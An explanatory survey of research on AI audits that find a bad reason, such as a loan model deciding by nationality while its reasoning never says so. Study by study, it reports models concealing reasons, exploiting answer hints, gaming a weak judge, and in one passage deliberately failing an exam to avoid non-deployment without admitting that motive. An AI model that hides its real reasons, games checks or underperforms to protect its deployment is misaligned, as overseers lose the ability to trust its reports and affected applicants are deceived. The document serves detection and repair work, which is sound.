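# Fixing the explanation or fixing the decision after an audit finds a bad reason

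## What an audit can find and what can be changed afterwards

An audit of an AI system is a check, by its operator or an outsider, of what the system's decisions depend on. Sometimes the audit finds a bad reason, such as a hiring model reacting to names or a language model copying an answer accidentally left in the question. The operator can then change the explanation given with each decision, change how the system decides, do both, or stop the system from deciding. These responses have different effects on the people involved. For example, an applicant whom a bank rejected because of her nationality gains little from a more honest rejection letter, though the letter may help a supervisor notice what went wrong.

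A small experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolates the problem unusually well. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, to act as a loan officer. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training strengthens those that score higher. Each invented applicant wanted $5,000 and had an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The researchers instructed the model to judge whether the applicant would repay, write out its reasoning, and then recommend approval or rejection. But they rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, regardless of income and expenses, which nearly cancelled out for every applicant. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score, as long as the format was right.

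The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 applications not used in training, its recommendations matched nationality about 99.5% of the time. It never gave nationality as a factor in its reasoning. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses (42.8% before training), but usually in an opening summary of the applicant's details.

The researchers built two applications that differ in a single word, and these show most clearly what the reasoning contained instead. In both, the applicant is a 65-year-old male administrator with a bachelor's degree, whose expenses of $64,355 exceed his income of $63,265 by $1,090 a year.

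| | Canadian applicant | American applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The $1,090 shortfall | A minor concern, outweighed by steady work and education | A sign of financial strain |
| The $5,000 loan | Small next to his income | A significant portion of his income |
| Recommendation | Approve | Reject |

For the American, the text adds that he may soon retire. Either passage would probably satisfy a supervisor who read it alone, because the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

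Arditi and colleagues call their work preliminary. They tested one model, and its earlier training as a chat assistant may have discouraged it from discussing nationality at all. But *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in models that nobody had trained to discriminate. The study tested seven such models on synthetic loan applications, varying one attribute at a time. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, its reasoning treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and a tolerable concern in the other. Of the responses where the decision flipped, 12.4% cited religion. The effect is far smaller than in Arditi and colleagues' experiment, and so far easier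 to miss.

### How the reason worked without appearing

The loan model's recommendation seems to depend mostly on its written reasoning rather than directly on the word "Canadian". The researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, kept the original reasoning word for word, and had the model produce a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. All of them would have flipped if the application alone determined the answer, and none would have if nationality affected it only through the reasoning.

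So nationality mostly shaped the reasoning, which then determined the recommendation, but nationality was never given as a reason in the text. There is therefore no offending sentence to delete, and a filter that searches the reasoning for nationality words will find only harmless recaps.

The significance of the 85% figure is open to dispute. Readers of the write-up pointed out that the reasoning often ends in something close to a verdict, such as "likely to repay the loan on time", so freezing the text largely fixes the answer. On that view, 85% is, if anything, lower than expected. A deeper objection was that the model may decide from nationality before it writes anything, then use the text to store the result. More training, or noisier training, might teach it to go back to the application and ignore its own reasoning.

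In reply, the researchers reran the test and let the model add to the frozen reasoning; 75% of recommendations then stayed the same. When they deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, the figure fell to 37%. These results fit the deeper objection fairly well, since the recommendations shifted back towards the stated nationality once the model could write some of the reasoning itself. The practical difficulty remains, because a reader of the finished text still sees a coherent financial argument.

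Experiments on a different model suggest how an unmentioned factor can influence a whole passage of reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes tests on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that received multiple-choice questions with a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The researchers selected responses that followed the professor without mentioning him. They cut the reasoning off after successive sentences, pasted the opening part into a prompt without the note, and had the model continue 100 times from each cut. The more sentences they transplanted, the more often the model generally reached the professor's answer. The note seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to mention or whether to go back over a doubtful step, with the effects adding up. In informal tests, stronger models that could easily answer the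 question themselves often agreed with the biased reasoning, so more careful reading is unlikely to be enough to detect the bias.

### Explanations and how to test them

For an audit, an explanation is any account of why a system decided as it did. The loan model's reasoning is a chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its answer. Other explanations come from separate tools, such as feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind two well-known attribution tools, LIME and SHAP, as fitting a simple, readable model to the complicated model's behaviour around one case and using the simple model as the explanation.

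A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. It can detect things that the chain of thought leaves out, but it can also mislead, because a model may contain information that doesn't affect its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint attached and looked only at responses that never mentioned the hint. At the end of the reasoning, a probe could tell which option the hint had favoured with more than 86% accuracy in two of the three models, compared with 20 to 25% for guessing. Accuracy remained high even when the model had not followed the hint. To find out whether the hint drove the answer, Mirtaheri and Belkin had to train separate probes, using labels they got by running each question with and without the hint.

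That comparison is a counterfactual test, which changes one feature, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the decision changes. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines a system's sensitivity to a feature using all pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. A pair is "responsive" if the two decisions differ, and sensitivity is the share of pairs that are responsive. The simplest audit tries pairs at random until one is responsive. Rare reliance on a feature therefore takes many tests to find. If the feature flips the decision in one pair in a hundred, an auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing a single flip.

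It is fairly easy to get the test for whether a decision depends on a feature wrong. A decision can agree with a feature without depending on it, so Mirtaheri and Belkin separate answers that switched to the hinted option from answers that would have been the same without the hint. Deleting a feature can also miss real dependence, because the model may happen to give the same answer without it. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid this problem by comparing two hints that point to different answers and checking whether the model follows each. Similarly, an auditor of loan decisions can replace "Canadian" with "American" instead of deleting the nationality. An edit can also change more than the auditor intended. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate attributes because the edited applications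 differed in other ways too.

A good explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what the decision depended on, so that a reader could predict how the decision would change if those factors changed. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model assesses two patients for heart disease and gives them different answers, although they differ only in age. A faithful explanation of either answer should mention the influence of age.

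They measured this across 18 leading models and 7,000 pairs of related cases. A second model had to predict the first model's answer on the related case, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model, so they do carry information. But 5 to 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, faced a dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It went straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. An average score like this shows that explanations are useful overall, but it is not much help in deciding whether to trust a particular one.

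In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) also distinguish between ways an explanation can fail. The model may reconstruct its reasoning from an answer already fixed, write text that helps it compute but doesn't reflect what it computes, or hide content in particular word choices. The loan model seems mostly to reconstruct its reasoning, although Arditi and colleagues thought its use of favourable phrases in place of "Canadian" also resembled hidden encoding. Each failure needs its own test, and Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers they reviewed (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) reports a full set of these tests.

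### Why a feature is off limits

A counterfactual test can show that a decision depends on a feature, but not whether that dependence is wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues are careful about this distinction. Their method also flagged the formality of an applicant's writing, and whether a lender may consider that is a separate judgement. A feature is illegitimate when law, policy or the purpose of the task rules it out, and which of these rules it out affects what counts as a repair.

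Sometimes the law forbids the feature. Article 6 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which covers consumer credit, bars lending conditions that discriminate by nationality against consumers legally resident in the European Union. It allows different conditions where objective criteria justify them, which seems to mean that a lender may distinguish applicants by income but not simply by nationality. Member states have had to apply the rules since 20 November 2026, according to the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Each decision affected by such a feature may wrong a particular person, however well the system performs overall.

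In other cases the feature is an accident of the data. Yadav and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for lung cancer in X-rays and may respond to pen marks on the film. Using pen marks is not illegal, but they have nothing to do with cancer, and a model that relies on them will fail at a hospital where nobody draws on the films. Removing the dependence should make the model work better at other hospitals. Their other example, a home zip code in loan decisions, is harder to deal with. A zip code may act as a proxy for race, meaning a permitted feature that carries much of the information in an illegitimate one. A lender can therefore leave race out of the data and still have a model whose decisions depend on it.

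Some features let a model cheat. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a 1-billion-parameter model to exploit answer hints in multiple-choice questions while producing plausible reasoning. It scored 98% with the hints and 38% without them, and never mentioned them. Using the hints defeats the purpose of the task, so the high score is no evidence of skill. The origin of the behaviour also matters, because a shortcut that training still rewards is likely to return after a repair. The loan experiment belongs under two of these headings. Nationality is the sort of feature that credit law forbids, and the model came to use it because the training score rewarded it.

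### Four states, and the moves between them

A decision may or may not rely on an illegitimate feature, and its explanation may or may not report such reliance, so there are four possible states.

| | Explanation reports reliance | Explanation does not report reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision relies on the feature | Reliance admitted | Reliance hidden |
| Decision does not rely on it | Reliance falsely reported | No reliance, none reported |

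Turpin and colleagues arrive at the same grid by treating the explanation as a prediction. An explanation that names the feature as the reason predicts that changing the feature would change the decision, and one that leaves it out predicts that the decision would stay the same. A counterfactual test then shows which predictions hold. False reports do occur. A model that Turpin and colleagues had trained to acknowledge hints sometimes used similar language on questions without a hint.

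The four states describe individual decisions, so one system can produce all four on the same day. Each remedy is meant to move decisions from one state to another.

Rewriting only the explanation leaves a decision in the top row. It can turn hidden reliance into admitted reliance, but it can just as easily do the reverse if the operator prefers an explanation that omits the bad reason. Training a model to admit its reliance is meant to turn hidden reliance into admitted reliance, with some risk of producing false reports. Removing the feature from the model, or retraining the model to decide on other grounds, is meant to move decisions to the bottom right cell. This may work for only some decisions, and if the model has also stopped mentioning the feature, its reliance in the others can end up hidden. Abstention, which means declining to decide a case and passing it to a person or another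 process, takes the decision off the grid. Whoever receives the case may also have bad reasons, which the audit of the model will not have tested for.

### Putting a number on hidden reliance

Two rates describe how a system's decisions are spread over the top row. The reliance rate is the share of cases in which the illegitimate feature determines the decision. The disclosure rate is the share of those cases in which the explanation admits it. Undisclosed reliance follows from the two:

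undisclosed reliance = reliance rate × (1 − disclosure rate)

Turpin and colleagues call this quantity the "effective cue influence rate" and use it to measure how much misbehaviour someone monitoring the reasoning could miss.

Suppose a lender processes 1,000 applications, nationality determines 200 of the decisions, and the explanations disclose this in 50 of those. The reliance rate is 20%, the disclosure rate is 25%, and undisclosed reliance is 0.20 × 0.75, or 15%, which is 150 applicants. Raising disclosure to 75% without changing the decisions would reduce undisclosed reliance to 5%. Cutting reliance to 5% would give the same figure if the explanations no longer disclosed any of it. But nationality would still determine 200 decisions after the first repair, compared with 50 after the second, so anyone comparing repairs needs to see both rates. The formula also ignores false reports,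 so a model whose explanations cited nationality for every decision, whether or not it was used, would have an undisclosed reliance of zero.

Both rates are harder to measure than the arithmetic suggests. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that the rate at which they acknowledged hints that had changed their answers ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. But the rate depends on how the responses are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. It also depends on which text is checked. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers, which may be all that an applicant sees.

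Researchers disagree on what counts as an admission. If a model writes that nationality is irrelevant and then decides by nationality, the judge in the loan study marks the reliance as hidden. Under the definition in Arcuschin and colleagues, the dismissal is a mention and so counts as disclosure. The loan study's rule seems better for an applicant trying to work out why the bank refused her, because being told falsely that nationality didn't matter is worse than being told nothing about it.

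The reliance rate can be confused with the gap in approval rates that audits of real systems often report, such as the 3.7 points for religion in Claude Sonnet 4. The gap is the decisions that flip in favour of a group minus those that flip against it, while the reliance rate counts both. A lender's model could turn down some women because they are women and an equal number of men because they are men, and so have a high reliance rate but no gap in approval rates.

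## Changing the explanation and leaving the decision alone

An operator who changes only the explanation leaves every applicant with the decision they already had. This is often an evasion, but sometimes the explanation is the faulty part. The simple model that a tool such as LIME or SHAP fits to the system can be wrong. If the tool attributes a rejection to nationality when it depended only on income, retraining the system to fix a fault it doesn't have could change sound decisions.

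### How a tool can blame the wrong feature

To score a feature's contribution, an attribution tool has to estimate what the system would have predicted without it. Most systems can't run with a missing input, so the tool substitutes a value, such as an average or a random draw from other cases. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them make assumptions of this kind. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median correlation between different methods' feature rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order, 0 no relationship). Two tools can therefore rank nationality differently for the same decision even if neither has a bug.

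SHAP divides the credit for a prediction using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. In principle, it reveals an applicant's features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change it makes to the expected prediction. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of computing that expectation. The interventional method fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the observational method uses correlations in the data to infer them from the known ones.

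Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income alone. Half the applicants are Canadian, with scores averaging 10 points above the overall mean, and half are American, with scores averaging 10 points below it. One American with a low income scores 30 points below the mean. In the observational calculation, revealing her nationality first lowers the expected score by 10 points, and revealing her income then lowers it by another 20. Revealing her income first lowers it by the full 30, and revealing her nationality then changes nothing. Averaging the two orders attributes 5 points of the drop to nationality and 25 to income, although the model never received her nationality, whereas the interventional calculation attributes none of the drop to nationality.

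Chen and colleagues found the same effect in US health survey data. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. The observational calculation still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, because it correlates with the other features.

They argue that an applicant refused a loan needs the interventional version, and they tested this on data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by importance and changed as many as ten of them, one at a time, to the average value. Following the interventional ranking cut the predicted risk of default far more than following the observational one. An applicant who gets the observational explanation may work hard to change something the model doesn't use, so correcting her explanation helps her even if the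 decision stands.

*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang et al., 2025) describes a related fault, which it calls explanatory inversion. An inverted explanation starts from the prediction and picks out features that correlate with it, instead of tracing how the inputs led to the prediction. The researchers trained models on artificial tables, images and sentences, then waited until test time, when the models could no longer learn, to add a feature that tracked the answer. For example, they trained a model to tell circles from squares, then put a bright pixel in the corner of every picture of a square. Several explanation tools credited the pixel with influencing the model's predictions. Adding it raised SHAP's inversion score for that model from 46.4 to 62.8, where 100 is complete inversion.

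Tan and colleagues say that the added feature leaves the predictions unchanged by design. This may not hold, because a model can respond to a bright pixel that was absent from its training data, and a tool that attributes importance to the pixel would then be correct. Their repair changes each feature slightly and marks down any whose attribution varies widely while the prediction stays the same. The repair generally lowered the inversion scores, but it reduced the rise caused by the added feature by only 1.8 points on average.

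Explanations can also be worse for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often the simple model inside explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP gives the same answer as the system it is meant to explain. The largest gap was in data on which law students pass the bar exam, where LIME's agreement for one racial group was 21.4 percentage points below its average. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to a few, as people often do to keep explanations readable. The group with the worst explanations was not always a minority. Retraining LIME with extra weight on its mistakes, which doesn't change the system's decisions, narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets when the system was a neural network.

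Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that the gap between two groups in the explanation equals the gap in the system's real decisions plus the difference in the tool's average error for the two groups. Suppose a system approves 60% of men and 50% of women, but the tool's simple model would approve 58% and 56%. The tool understates approvals for men by 2 points and overstates them for women by 6, so a real gap of 10 points looks like a gap of 2. Errors that differ between groups can also make an even-handed system look biased. An auditor who has only the explanation can't tell whether the errors are hiding a real gap or creating a false one.

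### What a test has to show first

Changing only the explanation is legitimate when a counterfactual test shows that the decision doesn't rely on the feature the explanation cites, because removing that feature from the explanation then corrects a false report. Testing a single disputed rejection takes only one pair of applications that differ in that feature, though a language model whose answers vary between runs has to process each version several times. Testing a claim about the whole system takes hundreds of pairs, since rare reliance is easy to miss.

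The test can miss a feature that acts only through a proxy. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses this as indirect influence. In redlining, for example, lenders avoided whole neighbourhoods, so race acted through address, and changing an applicant's race while keeping her address would reveal nothing. In the example of the lender who scores on income, the 5 points attributed to nationality misdescribe what the model used, but they do reflect a real difference in income between the two groups. Chen and colleagues see this as a use for the observational calculation, though they add that ordinary correlation analysis can find proxies too.

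A lender can usually defend using income, but if the feature behind the 5 points were a postcode, the audit would then have to test the postcode. It therefore seems best to correct the explanation the applicant receives but keep the tool's original output in the audit record, since that output may be the only sign of a proxy.

### When the reliance is real

If the test shows reliance, an explanation that leaves out the feature conceals the problem. This is called fairwashing, which Balagopalan and colleagues describe as overlooking a model's unfair behaviour by rationalising its predictions with explanations. The main finding of research on fairwashing is that an explanation can closely match an unfair system's decisions and still make the system look fair.

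Xin, Hooker and Huang (2025) demonstrated something similar in insurance pricing in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Interpretability*. Insurers often accompany their models with partial dependence plots, which chart how predicted risk varies with a feature such as the driver's age. In an account of the research, Huang and Hooker report that the team could modify a model so that its plot for age looked neutral while its predictions for real policyholders stayed largely the same. This shows that a neutral plot is weak evidence of neutral pricing, but because the researchers modified the model on purpose, it doesn't show how common the problem is among insurers.

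Such a chart may also make the next problem harder to catch, because a board that sees only the chart will probably record the matter as settled and have little reason to order another check. Huang and Hooker recommend looking at what the model does to actual customers, grouped by age band, location or other relevant factors, and treating the charts as signals to follow up. Differences between groups could still have legitimate causes, such as driving history, so an auditor would also need counterfactual tests.

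### How ordinary training can hide a reason

Explanations can stop matching decisions without anyone intending it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, traced one way this happens to a standard part of training. Developers commonly improve a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores responses roughly as a human judge would. The reward model receives only the prompt and the response. It can mark down a response that mentions breaking a rule, but it cannot detect a violation that the response doesn't mention.

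The researchers gave two tasks to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. In Math Book, the model answered multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt included a short "math book" containing the solution, but the researchers told the model not to use the book's solutions. In BiasQA, the model chose a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about, for example, a toolmaker and a client. The researchers told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. To measure how much the model relied on the solution or the profession, they replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and compared the answers.

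The model relied on the forbidden solutions from the start. It got 74.8% of the algebra problems right with the solution available and 56.7% without it, but acknowledged using the solution in only 1.6% of its responses. The reward model's scores suggest why training might make this worse. For 200 problems, the researchers had a larger model write two correct responses, one that admitted using the solution and one that didn't. The responses that admitted it scored lower on average when the prompt included the rule against using the solutions, but both kinds scored highly when the rule was left out.

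Ferreira and colleagues then generated 16 responses to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Accuracy on Math Book rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgement fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The test set has 254 questions, so that fall amounts to two or three responses. The more important result is that acknowledgement stayed rare while accuracy rose. Picking the best of 16 also raised accuracy when the solution was missing, from 56.4% to 78.6%, so copying doesn't explain the whole increase. The advantage of having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0.

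BiasQA gives clearer evidence that the selection increased reliance. Stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the profession's effect grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Acknowledgement rose less, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

Picking the best response leaves the model unchanged, so the researchers also trained it. They generated ten responses per question and used direct preference optimisation to push the model towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest-scoring one.

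Their remedy gives the reward model the result of a counterfactual test. They ran each question again with the protected information replaced, and if the answer changed, they added a confession to the original response before the reward model scored it. For Math Book, the confession was "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." In a stricter version, they added the confession only if the original answer was correct (or stereotyped, in BiasQA) and the new one was not. This table gives the share of responses with hidden reliance, where the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when it had the protected information and didn't acknowledge using it.

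| | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Trained with a confession whenever the answer changed | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Trained with the stricter rule for confessions | 23.6% | 12.3% |

On BiasQA, ordinary training made hidden reliance noticeably more common, and either version of the remedy reduced it to below its starting rate. On Math Book, the effects were small, and only the stricter version helped. These results come from the larger of the two reward models the researchers tried. With the smaller one, ordinary training left the rate of hidden reliance almost unchanged on BiasQA, at 13.2%.

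The remedy had a larger effect when the researchers used it to pick the best of 16 responses. The stricter version removed 41% of the advantage from having the solution, compared with 9% for the looser one, and 71% of the effect of the profession, compared with 32%. The stricter version probably works better because a model's answers vary by chance, so a changed answer doesn't always mean reliance. Adding the confession to every response had little effect, which suggests that the information from the test mattered more than the wording.

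The remedy seems to work largely by changing the decisions. It adds the confession to a response that relied on the book even if the model had already admitted using it, so the model gains nothing by being open. After training with the remedy, the model acknowledged using the book in only about 3% of Math Book responses, compared with 4.3% after ordinary training. The remedy removes some of the reward for silent reliance, which matters because penalties on a chain of thought can add to that reward.

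It also requires the operator to know in advance which information is off limits and to be able to replace it cleanly. The stricter version also requires knowing which answer that information favours. Ferreira and colleagues tested it on two controlled tasks, and a preliminary trial on 300 software questions showed only small improvements. The measurements are less reliable for BiasQA, where the model that identified acknowledgements agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample and tended to find admissions that weren't there. Hidden reliance may therefore be more common on that task than the table shows.

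### Why a true explanation can mislead

A rejection letter can mislead an applicant even if every statement in it is true, just as a Math Book response can mislead the reader about where the answer came from even if every step of algebra is correct. Suppose a bank correctly tells an applicant that her expenses exceed her income. Because she asked why the bank refused her, she will assume the shortfall made the difference and expect that anyone with the same finances would have been refused too. That belief is false if the bank approves people of another nationality with an identical shortfall, as the model in the loan study did.

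Some developers' standards for honesty cover this case. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's definition of honesty rules out creating false impressions through framing, omission or technically true statements.

An explanation can't mention everything, and most omissions are harmless. The letter can leave out the applicant's phone number if it had no effect on the decision. Omitting her nationality is different because it decided the case, and knowing that would change what she expects to happen to other applicants and to herself if she applies again.

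Cases in which both reasons mattered are harder to judge. Perhaps the bank approves Americans only if they have no shortfall, but approves Canadians either way. The letter then gives the applicant useful advice, since closing the shortfall would get her the loan. But it still hides the fact that a Canadian in her position wouldn't have had to close it, which she would need to know to complain.

The bank may have believed its own letter before the audit, but now it knows that nationality decided the case. If it keeps sending the letter, or a better-worded version, it is deceiving her, even if the letter contains everything the law requires.

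## Making the explanation admit the bad reason

The bank could stop deceiving the applicant without changing any decision, by having its system state openly that nationality decided her case. People who favour this approach usually object to the decision too. They argue that if developers can't reliably train out a bad reason, they should train the system to report it so that someone can catch each case, even though the system will keep relying on that reason.

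The argument is easiest to make for reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by means its designers didn't intend. Turpin and colleagues point out that designing a reward with no loopholes is extremely hard, because models often find ones nobody foresaw. A developer can't train a model to avoid an unknown loophole, but a model trained to admit to shortcuts in general might also admit to using that one.

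### Disclosure training before a flawed reward

Turpin and colleagues call their method verbalization fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice questions with and without a cue pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to the cued answer and its reasoning didn't admit the cue's influence, they had found undisclosed reliance to correct.

To correct it, they had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, take the reasoning Llama had written without the cue and edit it as lightly as possible, so that it acknowledged the cue and gave the cued answer because of it. They started from the uncued reasoning because a cue often distorts the reasoning written in its presence, as nationality did for the loan model. In one example, Llama had concluded without the cue that a state law on trade with Cuba was unconstitutional. The edited version mentions that an earlier response favoured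 a different option, and gives this as the reason for choosing that option. Where the cue had not changed the answer, they trained Llama on the uncued reasoning unedited, so that it would also learn not to claim an influence that wasn't there.

The study used seven cues, two of them in this training. One was a black square beside an option, after worked examples in which the square marked the correct answer. The other was a wrong first answer that the researchers had forced the model to give. They held back the other five:

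- a Stanford professor's opinion
- worked examples that included the question itself with a wrong answer
- an answer leaked in metadata
- an answer leaked in the code that checks responses
- a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

The next stage was reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. On 90% of the questions, the model earned the reward by giving the wrong answer that the cue pointed to. The other 10% had no cue, and the model earned the reward by answering correctly. All seven cues appeared at this stage.

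The researchers put two other versions of Llama through the same reward training. One had no preparation, and the other had first gone through bias-augmented consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore cues by training it to give the same reasoning on a question with a cue as it gave without the cue. The table shows the averages for the five cues left out of the preparation.

| Preparation | Disclosure rate before reward training | Undisclosed reliance before | Disclosure rate after reward training | Undisclosed reliance after |
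|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% | about 12% | 88% |
| Trained to ignore cues | 4% | 2.5% | 1% | 99% |
| Trained to disclose | 43% | 6% | 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cue in at least 99% of responses, so the differences in the last column come almost entirely from disclosure.

Before the reward training, however, teaching the model to ignore cues worked better, cutting reliance from 10% of responses to 2.5%. The model trained to disclose relied on cues slightly more than it had at the start, and still left more than half of that reliance undisclosed. When reliance is rare, preventing it reduces undisclosed reliance more efficiently than increasing disclosure does. At Llama's starting rates, lowering reliance by one percentage point removes about 0.9 points of undisclosed reliance, while raising disclosure by one point removes only 0.1.

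The order reversed because training rewarded following cues. This worked directly against what the second model had learned, and when that model started following cues again, it had no practice in mentioning them. Mentioning a cue did not affect the reward. The third model already reached some cued answers by discussing the cue, so training strengthened the discussion along with the answer.

Training a model to ignore cues may also change less than it appears to. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this method and three related ones on two small models, one of them Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had found that a few attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text, carry cues to the answer. Resetting these heads to their uncued values corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that cues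 still caused after training. The heads were therefore still carrying cues to the answer, which may be why a reward could restore the behaviour so easily, although Gupta and colleagues did not test that. In their experiments, bias-augmented consistency training also barely reduced Llama's reliance on unfamiliar kinds of cue. They asked for an answer without reasoning and put every training cue before the question, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the 2.5% figure may not hold in other settings.

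The case for disclosure in Turpin and colleagues' experiment therefore depends on the later reward. For an operator who repairs a model and trains it no further, the "before" columns apply, and there ignoring cues did better. The same may be true if later training doesn't favour the feature. But disclosure training can still help when the later reward doesn't involve the exact cue. When the researchers left three cues out of the reward training, all three models still learned to follow them in about 70% of responses. Undisclosed reliance on those cues was 15% for the model trained to disclose, 66% for the one trained to ignore cues and 63% for the unprepared one.

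### Rewarding accurate admissions

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) introduces a method that rewards explanations for helping to predict the model's behaviour. A second model reads the cued question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the cue changed the answer, the reasoning has to make that clear for the prediction to succeed. If the cue didn't change the answer, a false admission will probably lead to a wrong prediction. When a prediction fails, the first model rewrites its reasoning up to ten times, stopping when a prediction succeeds. Training then pushes the model towards the successful version and away from the failed one.

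Hase and Potts used this method on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model went from detecting 12% of cue-driven answers to detecting 87%, and it wrongly attributed the answer to the cue in less than 3% of the other cases. They report that the second model's accuracy rose by 35 percentage points overall. In a direct comparison, a score combining detection and false alarms rose by 27 points with their method and 5 with verbalization fine-tuning. They did not then reward the model for following cues, so it is unclear whether the gain would hold under the kind of pressure that Turpin and colleagues applied.

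Another approach is to leave the chain of thought alone and have the model write a separate report after its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce such a report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubtful judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for its answer and also earn one for admitting that it cheated.

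On average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. Like undisclosed reliance, this figure falls if the model misbehaves less often, so it isn't the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed.

A model that can fool the judge of its answers might also fool the judge of its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, reply that honesty should usually be the easier way to earn the reward for the confession. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, cheating earns more reward on average. The model could then deny cheating and again have a 50% chance of being believed. But an honest confession will earn more on average if the judge accepts it more than half the time, which should usually happen because the model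 can easily show how it cheated and the judge can easily check.

In one experiment that supports this, researchers asked a model for text with exact sentence lengths and trained it against a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the sentence's real length. The judge missed more and more of these failures as training went on. The same weak judge also scored the model's confessions, yet the model eventually confessed to nearly all of these failures.

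A wrong word count is easy to demonstrate, however. A judge might almost never notice a subtler fault unaided, and might also misunderstand an honest account of it. A model could then score better by reporting some trivial error instead. The loan model's fault seems closer to the subtle case, since nationality biased many small judgements in its reasoning.

Confessions have also been less reliable about a model's reasons than about its actions. Barak and colleagues found that a monitor reading confessions was often worse at detecting the influence of a hint or bias than one reading the chain of thought. They also tested whether the model would admit to deliberately failing an exam after learning that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. Training appeared to make these confessions worse. In most of the failed confessions, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly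 say it had done so to stay below the threshold, which is what an auditor looking for bad reasons needs to know.

### Unfamiliar features and larger models

Disclosure extends only partly to new cues. Before any reward training, verbalization fine-tuning raised disclosure from 1% to 54% on the two cues used in training and from 8% to 43% on the other five. Turpin and colleagues acknowledge that the five new cues were fairly similar to the two training cues. Hase and Potts also tested six cues held out of training, and the combined score for gpt-oss-120b reached 81%.

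The method worked much less well on cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. In an experiment with the model Qwen3-235B, these cues changed the answer almost as often as persuasive ones (18% versus 22% of the time). Training raised the combined score from 34% to 72% for persuasive cues, but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading ones. A lender's model may likewise use nationality as a reason not to approve a loan.

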